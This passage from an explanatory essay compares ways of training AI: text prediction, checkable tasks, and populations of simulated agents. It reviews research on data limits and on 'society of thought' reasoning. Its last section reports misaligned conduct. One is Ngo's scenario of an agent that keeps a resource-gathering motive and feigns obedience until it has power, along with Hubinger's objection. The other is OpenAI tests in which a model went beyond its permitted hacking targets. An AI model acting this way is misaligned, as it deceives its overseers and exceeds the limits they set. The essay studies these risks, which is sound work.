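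Evans and colleagues also claim that primate intelligence grew with the size of social groups rather than with the difficulty of the habitat. They cite Dunbar, but larger comparisons of primate species have since cast doubt on the link with group size. Their other example is a Sumerian scribe who kept grain accounts without understanding how the accounts served the economy. The accounting system could do more than he could, but it did not make him more intelligent.

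### Running out of data

In a second reply, Duéñez-Guzmán and colleagues accept that learning from human data has worked, but expect models to use up that data faster than people produce it. They also doubt that any fixed collection of data is enough. For example, a program that had learned everything people knew before the double-slit experiment, which showed that light behaves as a wave, could not have predicted the result.

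Models can write their own training text, but repeating this from one model to the next gradually removes whatever is unusual. Suppose an expression appears in one sentence in a thousand, and a new model learns from 1,000 sentences that an old model wrote. The chance that none of them contains the expression is 0.999^1000, or about 37%. If none does, later models that learn only from text produced this way cannot recover it.

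Reinforcement learners produce new data by acting, but in a small, unchanging world they end up repeating the same actions. Other agents might prevent this by providing an automatic curriculum, in which each discovery could lead to another. Duéñez-Guzmán and colleagues call this compounding innovation and suggest that it can come from crowding and arms races, from lasting relationships between individuals, and from individuals merging into larger units, as cells did when they formed bodies.

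They acknowledge that this is far from working. Multi-agent algorithms "still fail at compounding innovation", they write, and usually end in a fixed or repeating pattern. Each of their mechanisms has had only partial success alone, and they hope a combination will do better. The third mechanism may even hinder intelligence. As groups merge into larger units, their members tend to become simpler, because a capable member is harder to control. Ants and other highly social insects, for instance, have specialised castes with reduced brains.

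Developers have found other ways to get new data. OpenAI trained Astra partly on text from its earlier models and from specialised models that fill gaps in particular subjects. On tasks whose answers a program can check, a model can produce new attempts indefinitely, and the program keeps its mistakes from being treated as correct. This can lead to discoveries. Astra helped to prove that infinitely many pairs of prime numbers are at most 186 apart, using a proof that was not in any text it had learned from. The best earlier result was 240.

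The data argument is strongest where no program can check the answer, as in negotiation or politics. Simulated agents could supply experience in these areas, although someone would still have to show that it resembles real negotiation or politics. The argument is weaker for physics, because a simulated population could not have discovered the double-slit result unless the programmers had already written that behaviour of light into the simulation.

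### Arguments inside a single model

The third reply is that the successful models became social on their own. Kim and colleagues compared the written reasoning of two reasoning models, DeepSeek-R1 and QwQ-32B, on 8,262 problems with that of similar models that lacked the same training in reasoning. They used another model, Gemini 2.5 Pro, to look for signs of conversation, such as questions followed by answers, changes of viewpoint and disagreements.

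The reasoning models showed far more of these signs. The share of reasoning traces in which DeepSeek-R1 asked and answered its own questions was about 35 percentage points higher than its counterpart's, after adjusting for length. The traces also seemed to contain more distinct voices. *A closer look at the societies of thought paper* estimates an average of 2.9, compared with 1.4. Kim and colleagues call this a "society of thought".

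They then tested whether the conversation helps, using a number puzzle called Countdown. For example, a player given 25, 30, 3 and 4 and a target of 32 can answer (30 − 25 + 3) × 4. In a smaller version of DeepSeek-R1, they found a pattern of activity that accompanies expressions of surprise in conversation, such as "Oh!". Strengthening it raised the model's accuracy from 27.1% to 54.8%, and suppressing it lowered accuracy to 23.8%.

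In another experiment, the researchers trained Qwen-2.5-3B, a small base model, on the same puzzle. Accuracy counted for 90% of the reward and correct format for the other 10%. Accuracy rose from almost zero to about 58%, and the model's output increasingly questioned and contradicted its earlier statements, although the reward didn't count either behavior. The researchers also gave some models worked examples before this training, written either as a dialogue or as a monologue.

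| Model and stage of training | Accuracy after dialogue examples | Accuracy after monologue examples |
|---|---|---|
| Qwen-2.5-3B, step 40 | 38% | 28% |
| Llama-3.2-3B, step 70 | 11% | 5% |
| Llama-3.2-3B, step 150 | 40% | 18% |

The two versions of Qwen ended up with almost the same accuracy, so for that model dialogue mainly sped up learning. Dialogue examples about Countdown also helped a model learn to spot false political headlines. But the comparison was with a model that had seen no examples, so monologues might have helped just as much.

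It is less clear that the benefit comes from anything social. Strengthening a randomly chosen conversational pattern improved accuracy by only about 4 percentage points more than strengthening a random unrelated one. Strengthening the surprise pattern helped much more, perhaps because surprise prompts a model to check its work. The model made nearly six more checks per puzzle when that pattern was strengthened. The researchers' statistical analysis attributes only about a fifth of the gain to checking and similar habits, but it measures how often these habits occur, not how well the model uses them.

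*A closer look at the societies of thought paper* finds the training experiments convincing, but notes that strengthening one pattern might improve conversation and reasoning separately. It adds that models may use dialogue because their training text is full of it, and that another form of reasoning might work better. Written reasoning also doesn't always show how a model reaches its answer. Quanta Magazine's *Is AI reasoning right for the wrong reasons?* reports that researchers found in 2025 that 30% to 60% of reasoning models' steps had very little effect on their answers to maths questions.

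Even if the inner debate is real and useful, it is very different from life among other agents, because all the voices come from one network and share one reward. None of them can hide information from the rest, take their food or break a promise. The experiments give some support to part of premise 4, that habits of argument are useful outside social life. But the models learned these habits from human text and from rewards for correct answers, so the result also counts as a success for the rival route.

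Evans and colleagues nevertheless expect the next advances to come from designing richer societies of models, with hierarchies, specialists and deliberate dissent. Developers are already moving in this direction when they deploy models. Anthropic says in *Claude Fable 5.2* that its model can coordinate hundreds of subordinate agents, or even more than a thousand. But this means using trained models as a team rather than training them in a population.

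### What each route costs

A population would have to offer a large advantage to be worth its extra costs.

| | Text prediction | Checkable tasks | Simulated populations |
|---|---|---|---|
| **What people have to supply** | Text, collected and filtered | Problems and a way to check answers | A world that rewards many different skills |
| **Whether the problem shifts during training** | No | Only if developers change the tasks | Yes, whenever other agents learn |
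| **How to measure progress** | Loss on text held back from training | Share of new problems solved | Contests with fixed opponents, and separate tests of transfer |

Building the environment may be the hardest part of this approach. Ngo pointed out that even the best video games of 2020 fell far short of supporting the flexible use of objects that might have made intelligence worthwhile for our ancestors. If agents can only move, eat and fight, they have little reason to learn anything else, however clever their rivals are.

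The shifting problem also makes training less stable and progress harder to measure. With 10 agents there are 45 possible pairs, and with 100 there are 4,950. If each pair needs 100 games for a reliable comparison, testing the larger population once takes 495,000 games. The result would still only rank the agents against one another, whereas a lower loss on the same unseen text means a model has become better at predicting it.

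The established routes have drawbacks too. Text is readily available only because people spent centuries writing it, and someone has to write the problems or the checker for checkable tasks. Self-play in a game needs only the rules, but it has not removed the need for text, since SPIRAL and GameSmith both started with models already trained on text.

### What a population would teach agents to want

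Training in a population may also affect what agents want. In *Multi-agent safety*, Ngo argued that agents would develop lasting motives to do whatever helped them in almost every situation during training, which would likely include gathering resources and building coalitions.

Suppose a developer takes an agent that wants to amass resources and trains it briefly to run a company without enriching itself. The agent could lose its old motive, or it could keep the motive and infer that it will eventually gain more by appearing obedient until it has more power. Ngo thought the second outcome more likely because it requires only one new inference, while the first requires removing a goal that very long training had reinforced. The agent would behave the same way in both cases until it had enough power.

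His remedy was to teach obedience early. Humans would give instructions inside the simulated world, with large rewards for following them and large penalties for ignoring them. The instructions would often conflict with the agents' existing goals, so that the agents could not always get rewards for both gathering resources and obeying.

Evan Hubinger, an AI safety researcher, objected that the same problem could return. Agents that had already learned to value survival and resources might follow instructions only as a way to get both. Such an agent would receive exactly the same reward as one that valued obedience for its own sake, so reward could not be used to distinguish them. Hubinger added that this difficulty applies to other ways of training AI.

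Ngo agreed that this was a concern but hoped that timing would help, since the instructions might start before other motives had become fixed, 20% of the way through training instead of 99%. Another reader pointed out that if agents obeyed a voice from the sky, one of them could climb a tree and shout "bring food". The agents would then learn to distrust any instruction that did not sound exactly like the usual ones, perhaps including real instructions from people outside the simulation.

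Softmax is more hopeful, arguing that individuals who depend on one another can come to share a deeper goal, the flourishing of their group, as liver and muscle cells do in a body. It calls this organic alignment and contrasts it with control by rules or commands, which it expects to fail as AI becomes more capable than the people giving the orders. It plans to start with small groups of simulated agents, combine them into larger groups, and continue until the agents can align with humans in the same way.

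The comparison with cells is less reassuring than it sounds, because bodies also rely on control. They remove damaged cells and suppress harmful mutations, as Duéñez-Guzmán and colleagues describe, and cancer can result when this fails. Cells in a body also cannot survive alone, which is hardly true of the capable agents Softmax wants to build.

Softmax and Ngo could also both be right. An agent that cares about its group may treat everyone else as a competitor, and the group in a simulation might not include any humans. In Baker's Oasis game, two agents learned to cooperate and kept a third from the food, which is the kind of coalition that worried Ngo.

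There is little direct evidence on either side. Softmax's mission statement contains aims but no results. The foraging experiments show that agents fight or share depending on their rewards and surroundings, but they did not test whether either behavior persists after later training for another purpose.

Language models provide some indirect evidence. OpenAI gave its models difficult or impossible hacking tasks and checked whether they went beyond the target they had permission to attack. GPT-5.6 Sol did so 48% of the time when tested without its usual safeguards, and GPT-6 Astra never did. Models can therefore learn to overstep limits without training among simulated rivals, and different training can produce a model that doesn't do so in the test. OpenAI says its improvements ranged from how it chose pre-training data to how it graded answers during reinforcement learning, which fits Ngo's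 advice to start early. But Astra is a new model, not a retrained version of Sol, so the comparison doesn't show whether later tuning can remove a motive that an agent already has.

A more direct test would raise one population with scarce food and another with plenty, then train both equally to share a common store with strangers. Researchers would then give each agent control of a new kind of resource, with no penalty for hoarding it. If the agents raised with scarce food hoarded more, the motive they learned under scarcity would have survived the later training, as Ngo feared. Softmax's hopes would gain support if agents raised to depend on one another also shared with strangers who had nothing to offer in return, including humans.
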